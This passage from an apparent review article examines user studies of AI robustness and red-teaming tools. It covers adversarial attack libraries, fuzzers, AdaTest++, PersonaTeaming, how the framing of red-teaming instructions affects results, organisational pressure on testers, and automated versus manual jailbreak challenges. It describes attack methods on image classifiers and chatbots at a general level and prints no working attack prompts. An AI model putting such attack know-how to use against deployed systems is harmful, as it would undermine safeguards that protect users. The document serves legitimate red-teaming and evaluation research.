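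### Running an attack and writing a new one

*LSTAR Framework* (Tran, 2024), a master's thesis from the University of Washington, comes closer to real testing. Tran built a small software library for training neural networks and attacking them, then gave it to 12 computer-science students. The students worked remotely and thought aloud while Tran recorded their screens. All 12 completed all four tasks.

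| Task | Average time (minutes) | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a network on handwritten digits | 16.9 | 6.9 | 31.7 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 7.4 | 3.8 | 21.3 |
| Train another network on small colour photographs | 5.7 | 4.2 | 11.8 |
| Write a new attack and run it | 38.1 | 21.9 | 78.2 |

The students got faster with practice. Training the second network took them about a third as long as training the first, even though it involved new data and several settings. Most adapted example code from the documentation. The few who read the documentation without relying on the examples were slower on the first task but faster on the other three. With so few people this could be chance, but it suggests that copying examples helps testers get started without teaching them much about the tool.

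The last task required the basic iterative method, which takes several small FGSM steps, recalculates the direction after each, and keeps the total change within $\varepsilon$. LSTAR already contained projected gradient descent, which is nearly the same algorithm, so the students had a close model to follow. The image format held many of them up, because they struggled to load the images into the graphics card's memory. Someone adapting a tool to data from a car's camera would probably face this kind of problem too, and an attack benchmark would not reveal it.

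Other difficulties came from missing background knowledge. Some students asked what the attacks do to an image, and several didn't know how many neurons to give each layer. About half were surprised that the library printed numbers without charts. The students rated their overall experience at 0.42 on a scale from −2 to +2, slightly above neutral.

It is encouraging that all 12 students finished, but this doesn't rule out frequent failures. If 22% of such students could not finish, a group of 12 would still all succeed about 5% of the time. Tran also told the students which attack to run and supplied the value of $\varepsilon$ for the last task. The students did not have to decide whether a network was robust enough for some purpose, which is what a practitioner needs to know.

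### What is missing for the established libraries

User tests of the widely used attack libraries seem to be very rare, if there are any. In Tran's study, students used LSTAR and then compared it with the documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an attack library, and of Keras, a library for building neural networks. They found the matching parts about equal. This is weak evidence of how usable ART is, because the students had worked with LSTAR for over an hour but had only read about ART.

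A proper test would have to look for mistakes that produce no error message. Suppose an engineer wants to allow changes of 8 brightness levels out of 255. If her software stores brightness as a number from 0 to 1, she should enter 8/255, or about 0.031. If it stores brightness from 0 to 255 and she enters 0.031, the attack can change each pixel by only about a thirtieth of one level. Almost every attack will fail, so the detector will look robust. A study that recorded only whether participants finished would count this as a success.

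ART's default of five random starting points is a real example of such a trap, because it made models look more robust than they were in the AttackBench comparison. Researchers could easily give testers ART with this default and count how many notice that something is wrong.

*TA3* (Jin and Chen, 2024) presents a tool of the same name, designed to give people more control over robustness tests. Jin and Chen argue that testers need to choose attack settings, select images and study the results repeatedly, and that ordinary test software does little to support this. The tool changes one pixel at a time to attack decision trees, which are models that classify an image through a series of yes-or-no questions. It then shows which images, classes and parts of the tree are most vulnerable.

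TA3 also separates how often an attack changes a tree's answer from how often it turns a right answer into a wrong one, which a simple success rate can mix up. Suppose a tree sorts 200 images into two classes, and an attack changes its answer on 50 of them, 35 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The "attack-breach rate" counts all the changes, so it is 50/200, or 25%. The "adversarial-impact rate" counts only the changes from right to wrong, so it is 35/200, or 17.5%. In Jin and Chen's tests on one set of colour photographs, some attacks on the deepest tree accidentally corrected its mistakes.

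Jin and Chen's evidence for TA3 comes from their own case studies. They trained decision trees on three image collections and used TA3 to examine, for instance, whether deeper trees resist attacks better. On two of the collections, the more accurate trees seemed easier to attack. The case studies show that TA3 works and that its inventors can learn something from it. The complexity of the workflow, which they say confirms the need for better support, doesn't show that their interface helps. No outside testers took part, so we don't know whether others would find these patterns, or find them faster with TA3 than with a short script.

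### Where people get stuck with a powerful tool

The attack libraries lack a usability study, but software security has one that covers a fuzzer. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and records those that make it crash. The technique clearly works when experts use it. Plöger, Meier and Smith report in *A Qualitative Usability Evaluation of the Clang Static Analyzer and libFuzzer* that Google has found and fixed more than 20,000 bugs this way in Chrome alone.

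The same team then compared two popular fuzzers, AFL and libFuzzer, in a larger experiment (Plöger, Meier and Smith, 2023). 47 computer-science students worked for up to 20 hours each. Only 17 of them (36%) completed all the tasks, and even they struggled with some of the necessary steps, which they found complex and confusing. AFL did better overall, though both fuzzers had strengths and weaknesses.

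Much of the work with a fuzzer happens before and after the search itself, and an attack library requires similar steps:

| Step | With a fuzzer | With an attack library |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the tool | Pass its inputs to the right part of the program | Give it access to the model's answers and often its gradients |
| Prepare the search | Compile the program so that the fuzzer can see which code runs | Set the range of pixel values and the largest allowed change |
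| Run it | Choose starting inputs and decide when to stop | Choose an attack and the number of attempts |
| Use the result | Trace each crash to a fault in the code | Check the altered inputs and work out what they have in common |

With libFuzzer, the tester has to write a small function that receives raw data from the fuzzer and passes it to the code under test. AFL can often run a complete program that reads a file, so it may need less new code, which could be one reason it did better. A tester who can't complete the task in the first row of the table won't benefit from either fuzzer's search algorithm.

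This result is more worrying than a poor result from a short session would be, because the students had up to 20 hours and most still didn't finish. Someone who does badly in 15 or 20 minutes, the length of a round in the AdaVision study, may just need more practice. However, these participants were students, and a professional who uses a fuzzer every month may no longer find it as difficult as it was in the first week.

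Experience doesn't seem to remove the problems entirely. In *A Qualitative Analysis of Fuzzer Usability and Challenges*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues interviewed 18 fuzzer users from diverse fields and also found critical usability problems. Interviews with current users are likely to miss people who gave up on fuzzing. Plöger and colleagues could observe such people because they recruited students before knowing who would succeed.

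These results don't transfer directly to AI testing, and they carry over only in part even to other fuzzers. *Human Side of Smart Contract Fuzzing* (2025) points out that smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, keep state from earlier transactions, while traditional fuzzers test each run in isolation. Testers of smart contracts therefore face additional difficulties. An attack library differs even more. Its users have a harder job in one respect, because a misclassification, unlike a crash, isn't always a real failure. The image may be unrecognisable or have the wrong label. On the other hand, a standard image classifier may be easier to connect to a tool than a large C program. The 36% is therefore not an estimate for ART, but it is a good reason not to assume that a tool is usable because experts get impressive results with it.

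### Practitioners' agreement about audits

Another way to involve practitioners is to ask them what a robustness audit should include. An audit goes further than a test because the auditor must judge whether all the available evidence supports a robustness claim. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 audit requirements from 74 papers, which they selected from 2,890 records. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate every requirement, and 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement. They classified 41 requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported.

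The survey also collected 586 substantive comments, which may be more useful than the ratings. They led to a 44th requirement, about components that a company gets from outside suppliers and doesn't control. Respondents also raised practical questions about the access and evidence that an auditor needs. Access limits which tools an auditor can use. An auditor who can only send inputs to a system and read its answers can't run an attack that needs the model's gradients, however easy the software is to use.

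Practitioners' high level of agreement with the requirements doesn't show that an audit meeting them would work. They rated statements about what an audit should do, and few people would object to, say, documenting the limits of the evidence. An auditor could document those limits carefully and still miss that the detector fails on snowy signs. The ratings also can't show whether two auditors who follow the requirements would reach the same conclusion about the same system, or how long they would take. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups of auditors a system with known weaknesses, have only one group follow the requirements, and compare the groups' conclusions.

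Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements' effectiveness in real audits "has not yet been evaluated", and claim only that practitioners consider them relevant and applicable. Since nearly every requirement received strong support, the ratings are also little help to a team with a small budget that must decide which ones to drop.

### What the AI Act and NIST ask for

Legal duties could change the incentives that keep teams from testing. The EU's AI Act makes providers responsible for ensuring that high-risk systems consistently achieve an appropriate level of robustness (Articles 15 and 16). Providers that breach their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Owotogbe and colleagues note. These duties don't apply yet because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027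 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026).

Article 15 sets a standard for the AI system but does not require evidence from the people who test it. A carmaker's engineers could misconfigure an attack library, get a reassuring result and file it in good faith. The result would be poor evidence of robustness, but the article does not require a user study that might have exposed the misconfiguration.

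The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to addressing whether practitioners can use these methods. Under Measure 2.13, organisations should evaluate and document how effective their testing metrics and processes are. An organisation could do this by checking whether its engineers find planted bugs and describe them correctly. But the measure doesn't specify a user study, so a comparison of attack success rates could also satisfy it, and the framework is voluntary.

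## What have user studies shown about red teaming of generative models?

User studies suggest that language models can help people red-team generative models, and that different testers find quite different problems. Most of these studies can't show how much a particular tool helps because they lack a baseline condition. The largest exception is Park and colleagues' study, in which AI agents more than tripled auditors' success rate.

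### No answer key

It is harder to judge whether an attack succeeded on a chatbot than on a stop-sign detector, which either finds the sign or misses it. A chatbot can answer a question acceptably in thousands of ways, and people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Two of the 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found it hard to say whether a model violates copyright when it answers a request for an Ed Sheeran song's lyrics, so they didn't know whether to count that as a successful attack. Another, who was working abroad, struggled to judge prompts about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from his home country's. None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although a copyright lawyer could probably have helped them judge the lyrics request.

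Disagreements between judges can be larger than the effect of a tool. Suppose a strict judge counts 30 of a tester's 100 chatbot replies as harmful and a lenient judge counts 15. If a new tool raises the lenient judge's count to 20, the tool makes a difference of 5 replies, while the choice of judge made a difference of 15. A user study therefore needs the same judges for every condition.

Judgments of harm also depend on the judge's background. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. The ratings alone don't show who was right, but a red team of outsiders would probably report fewer problems.

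In a study by Kim and colleagues, 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul tried to get language models to express stereotypes about people like them. Participants used their experience of discrimination to decide what to test. All 20 belonged to the stereotyped group, so the study can't show whether they found more than graduates of Seoul's universities would have. Participants also reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, along with a greater sense of agency. For safety, the researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, such as disturbed sleep. This was sensible, but the study may therefore understate the strain on an unscreened team.

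### AdaTest++: dividing the work with a language model

AdaTest, described earlier, has a language model write tests similar to the ones a tester already has. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues argue in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) that this gives the tester too little control over what the model writes. Their extended version, AdaTest++, lets testers describe in plain language the tests they want, such as sentences about friendship. It also shows the topics explored so far as a tree, with the number of passed and failed tests in each, and adds "Not sure" to the two existing verdicts.

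To design AdaTest++, researchers watched six experts on the social effects of algorithms use a prototype, then turned the experts' strategies into five fill-in-the-blank requests for the language model. One expert noticed that a sentiment model rated "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would misread other sentences with a cheerful first half. The tester makes guesses like this, the language model quickly writes many examples to test them, and the tester interprets the results.

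Six practitioners from a large technology company then tried the finished tool. After a 20-minute introduction, they worked alone for 30 minutes. Three looked for identity-related bias in Microsoft's sentiment service, and three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot based on GPT-3.

| Average per participant | Sentiment service | Question-answering bot |
|---|---|---|
| Tests marked as failed | 27.6 | 19.6 |
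| Tests marked as passed | 24.0 | 21.3 |
| Tests marked "Not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Topics created | 3.3 | 5.6 |

Participants were unsure about 13% of the tests they saved for the bot, compared with 3% for the sentiment service. For example, they were unsure about the bot's answer that the Alps are the most popular place for a skiing holiday, but they counted its answer that the best band is probably Radiohead as a failure. The instructions defined a failure as an answer that is very likely false, which doesn't settle either case. If the tool had offered only "pass" and "fail", the failure counts would have hidden this uncertainty.

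About four fifths of the failures in the sentiment service, and nearly two thirds of those in the bot, came from tests that the language model wrote. This shows that people used the model's help, but not that they found more failures because of it. Everyone used AdaTest++, so there was no baseline for judging how much its new features helped. Rastogi and colleagues compare the rate of about 0.8 failures per minute with the 0.6 to 2 reported for the original AdaTest, but the earlier participants tested other systems and had easier tasks. Participants used the fill-in-the-blank requests more in the second half of the session, so 30 minutes may have been too short to show the requests' full value.

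The study is more informative about how people test. The six participants created 27 topics, and only two overlapped, partly because the participants worked on two different systems. Even so, a fourth tester for either system would probably have found something new. A team that relies on one person's session will miss a lot.

The study also found confirmation bias. Two participants who suspected the bot was bad at arithmetic saved the sums it got wrong and ignored the ones it got right. If a bot gets 5 of 50 sums wrong and the tester saves only those 5, her folder looks the same as if the bot had failed every time.

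### PersonaTeaming: three sessions in a fixed order

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built around personas, which are short descriptions of imagined people. In its interactive version, PersonaTeaming Playground, the tester writes a persona and the software rewords test prompts to suit it. The tester can then edit the results or ask for suggestions. Eleven people who evaluate and red-team generative AI for a living took part in three sessions.

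| Session | Length | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 minutes | None, so participants reworded the prompts themselves |
| 2 | About 10 minutes | Software reworded prompts by risk category and style |
| 3 | About 30 minutes | PersonaTeaming Playground |

Everyone did the sessions in this order, so the study can't separate the effect of the tools from that of practice. Suppose neither tool helps, but practice gets a tester one more harmful reply per ten minutes in each later session. If she gets two in the first session, which lasts ten minutes, she will get three in the second. In the third, she will get four per ten minutes, or 12 in total, because it lasts 30 minutes. Tiredness could have the opposite effect and hide a real benefit. Deng and colleagues didn't counterbalance the order because each session built on the previous one, and they acknowledge the problem.

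All the participants found the persona-based prompts more "organic" than those from the second session. But they had spent more time with the personas and had seen them last, and most of them knew the researchers through their networks, so this preference is weak evidence that the prompts were better.

The paper also reports that participants who edited the reworded prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.94), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). It suggests that testers should spend their time refining prompts instead of writing more personas. That may be good advice, but skilled testers could also be better at seeing what to edit. Time spent on personas leaves less time for editing, so the two correlations may largely reflect the same trade-off. The researchers say they left out quantitative comparisons that weren't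 robust, and with only 11 participants, the correlations they kept are likely to overstate the true relationships.

The interviews showed that people were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when they wrote in the first person, which counting failures would have missed. Ten of the 11 participants wrote a persona based on themselves, and one said that "Writing 'I' felt too close". Testers who hold back will find fewer failures, and a team could mistake that for a sign that its model is safe. Third-person personas might reduce this problem, but the researchers warn that they may also make the tests less like real use.

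### What testers are told to look for

Testers need instructions, and these could influence what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* by reviewing past work and running simulations. The review covered 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some named a particular risk, such as medical harm, while others asked for any bad behaviour without defining harm. The review does not show whether these differences changed what testers found.

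The evidence for an effect comes from the simulations, which had no human participants. Language models acted as the tester, the system under test and the judge. The researchers started with instructions from five real exercises with human testers. A model rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, physical safety and mental health) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same model then wrote 100 attack prompts from each version. The researchers ran each prompt on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts, of which they could analyse 20,812.

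| Feature of the instructions | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad risk / narrower risk / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| No examples / examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| No definition of harm / definition of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

These figures are less certain than one might expect from 20,812 attempts. The researchers varied the level of detail themselves, but whether the instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from. Comparing instructions with and without examples therefore means comparing five sets of instructions that also differ in other ways, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. The result for length is also uncertain, because long instructions had the highest raw success rate but short ones did best after the analysis adjusted for other differences.

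The results don't lead to simple advice about how detailed the instructions should be, because the effect of detail varied by type of harm. Instructions that named one specific harm had the highest success rate for psychological harm (22.7%, compared with 20.7% for the broad version) but the lowest for harm to autonomy (15.3%, compared with 19.2%). Because these instructions named only one harm of each kind, the results may depend on which harms the researchers chose.

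The paper concludes that the kind of harm named in the instructions matters nearly as much as which model is under test. In its analysis, a typical change in the kind of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of model shifts them by 1.31. Some effect is to be expected, because asking about a different harm changes what is being tested. This makes the result unlike the framing effect in psychology, where people respond differently to the same problem in different words. The practical advice is still sound. If a company reports that red teaming found little, readers need to know what it asked its testers to find.

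It's unclear whether human testers would respond in the same way. The researchers suggest that definitions lower the success rate because they may trigger safety refusals. If the refusals come from the model acting as the tester, people wouldn't have this problem, and a clear definition might even help them. The main patterns held when a more advanced model acted as the tester, so they weren't peculiar to one model, but they may not hold for people. The paper says that simulations can't replace research with human participants.

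### What organisations allow testers to find

The organisations that testers work for also decide when they test and what happens to their findings. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China, including in-house testers, outside contractors, managers and university researchers. They found that red teaming often starts only after the software is finished, and sometimes just before its release. By then, fixing a serious problem is expensive and may delay the release.

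Several participants described pressure to find fewer problems. One said his boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the testers should let the defending team win. Another participant's team showed it could interfere with the sensors of a weather-prediction system, and managers ordered the team to stop the attacks. In one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side.

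Organisations can also restrict what gets tested. An outside expert testing a government chatbot was given a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would use them. This method could easily miss harmful answers that contained none of those terms. A participant at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would probably go after the worst one. A company with that aim has little reason to buy a tool that finds more failures.

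These accounts come from a small group recruited through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half of the participants had under a year of red-teaming experience. The accounts show that such pressure exists, but not how common it is. Managers might also have described some of these events differently. Still, the interviews revealed a problem that a laboratory study would miss. If a manager stops a team from acting on its findings, the team makes no correct fixes, however many failures the tool helped it find.

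Eleven of the 15 testers in the main round of interviews had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which participants called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Newer tools may have solved some of these problems. One participant had already used ChatGPT to produce variations of his test material, and his whole team adopted the method.

### Comparing people with automated testers

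In the largest comparison here, users solved a larger share of challenges with automation than by hand. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges on a public website. Users solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried only by hand, 63.1% of those where they combined manual and automated work, and 76.9% of those where they used only automation. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the site.

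Users chose their own methods, so these figures don't show how much automation would help a given tester. People who can write a program to attack a language model may also be better at attacking one by hand. The researchers' classification of sessions probably widened the gap. Their first rules labelled sessions with at most 10 requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who tried twice and gave up counted as a manual failure. Some users may have turned to automation only after failing at a hard challenge by hand, so the lower score for the mixed approach doesn't mean that human involvement made attacks less successful.

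The website also checked automatically whether a user had solved a challenge, so nobody had to decide whether a reply was harmful, which is often the difficult part of red teaming. Mulla and colleagues therefore mainly compared how well people and programs search for solutions, a task where a program's speed is a big advantage.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why it is difficult to compare human and automated attacks fairly, even with a clear measure of success. Participants in open competitions range from beginners to experts, so their average result is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do. Success per attempt is also a poor measure, because automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts. It may be better to compare what each approach finds for the same money or in the same time, including the time people spend setting up the automated method and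 checking its results.

Park and colleagues' study avoids self-selection because its auditors worked both with and without AI agents, but it is unclear how much the auditors' own judgement contributed to the final reports.

### Would automated testers make user studies unnecessary?

A user study of a testing tool is pointless if programs write the tests, judge the replies and retrain the model. Automated testing is also cheaper to repeat and spares people from eliciting disturbing content.

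But people usually still choose what to test, judge how serious the results are and decide whether to release the model. The framing simulations support the importance of choosing what to test, since the results of automated testing varied with the instructions. On severity, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that individual model judges were unreliable on replies from a model under attack. According to the interviews in China, managers overruled testers on release for commercial reasons, which a better attack program wouldn't prevent.

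This reply may not always hold. In the framing study, a model already rewrote the instructions, and better model judges may eventually assess severity well enough. The release decision seems harder to hand to a model, because the company remains responsible for the consequences. For now, automation seems to change whom user studies should observe, and it may be more useful to study the manager who reads the results than the tester who writes the prompts.

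Suppose an automated tester reports 2,000 harmful replies, 20 of which are dangerous enough to stop a release. A manager who reads a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of seeing any of the 20. Software that lists the most serious replies first could help, unless it misclassifies the dangerous ones as mild. Researchers could test this by giving managers reports that contain known serious failures and recording how many notice the failures and delay the release.

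Automation doesn't fully protect people from harmful content either, because someone still has to check the output. Feffer and colleagues read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing their simulation results. Ren and colleagues found that most companies offered their testers no formal psychological support.

### Can language models replace the participants?

Researchers could also run user studies with language models in place of human participants. This is tempting because a study may need more than a hundred testers to detect a medium effect, and practitioners are hard to recruit.

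In tests of the automated version of PersonaTeaming on six models, an average of 15.3% of attacks succeeded without personas and 22.3% with automatically generated personas of red-teaming experts. Personas of ordinary users had little effect on the success rate but made the prompts more varied. So personas can improve an automated tester, but these results don't show that a model with the persona of a yoga instructor tests a chatbot as a real yoga instructor would.

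Deng and colleagues say their generated personas can be stereotypical and fall far short of real people's expertise and experience. One practitioner in their study thought most of the reworded prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. This would be a serious weakness in a study like Kim and colleagues', where participants drew on discrimination they had experienced to choose their tests.

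Neither PersonaTeaming nor the framing study had people and simulated testers do the same task, so neither can show how closely the two kinds of tester agree.

One way to check simulated testers would be to repeat a tool comparison that researchers have already run with people. In the CheckList study, a list of capabilities helped testers much more than templates did. If simulated testers showed the same pattern, that would be some evidence in their favour. But a language model has probably read about negation, typos and the other items on the list, so a model working without the list wouldn't be like a person who hadn't thought of them. The list could then wrongly appear useless in the simulation.

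Simulated testers may still be useful for pilots, for instance to check that a task is possible before paying practitioners to attempt it. They are less suited to measuring usability, because a model that receives the tool's output as text can't overlook a button. The model may also lack a human tester's reluctance to write harmful prompts in the first person.
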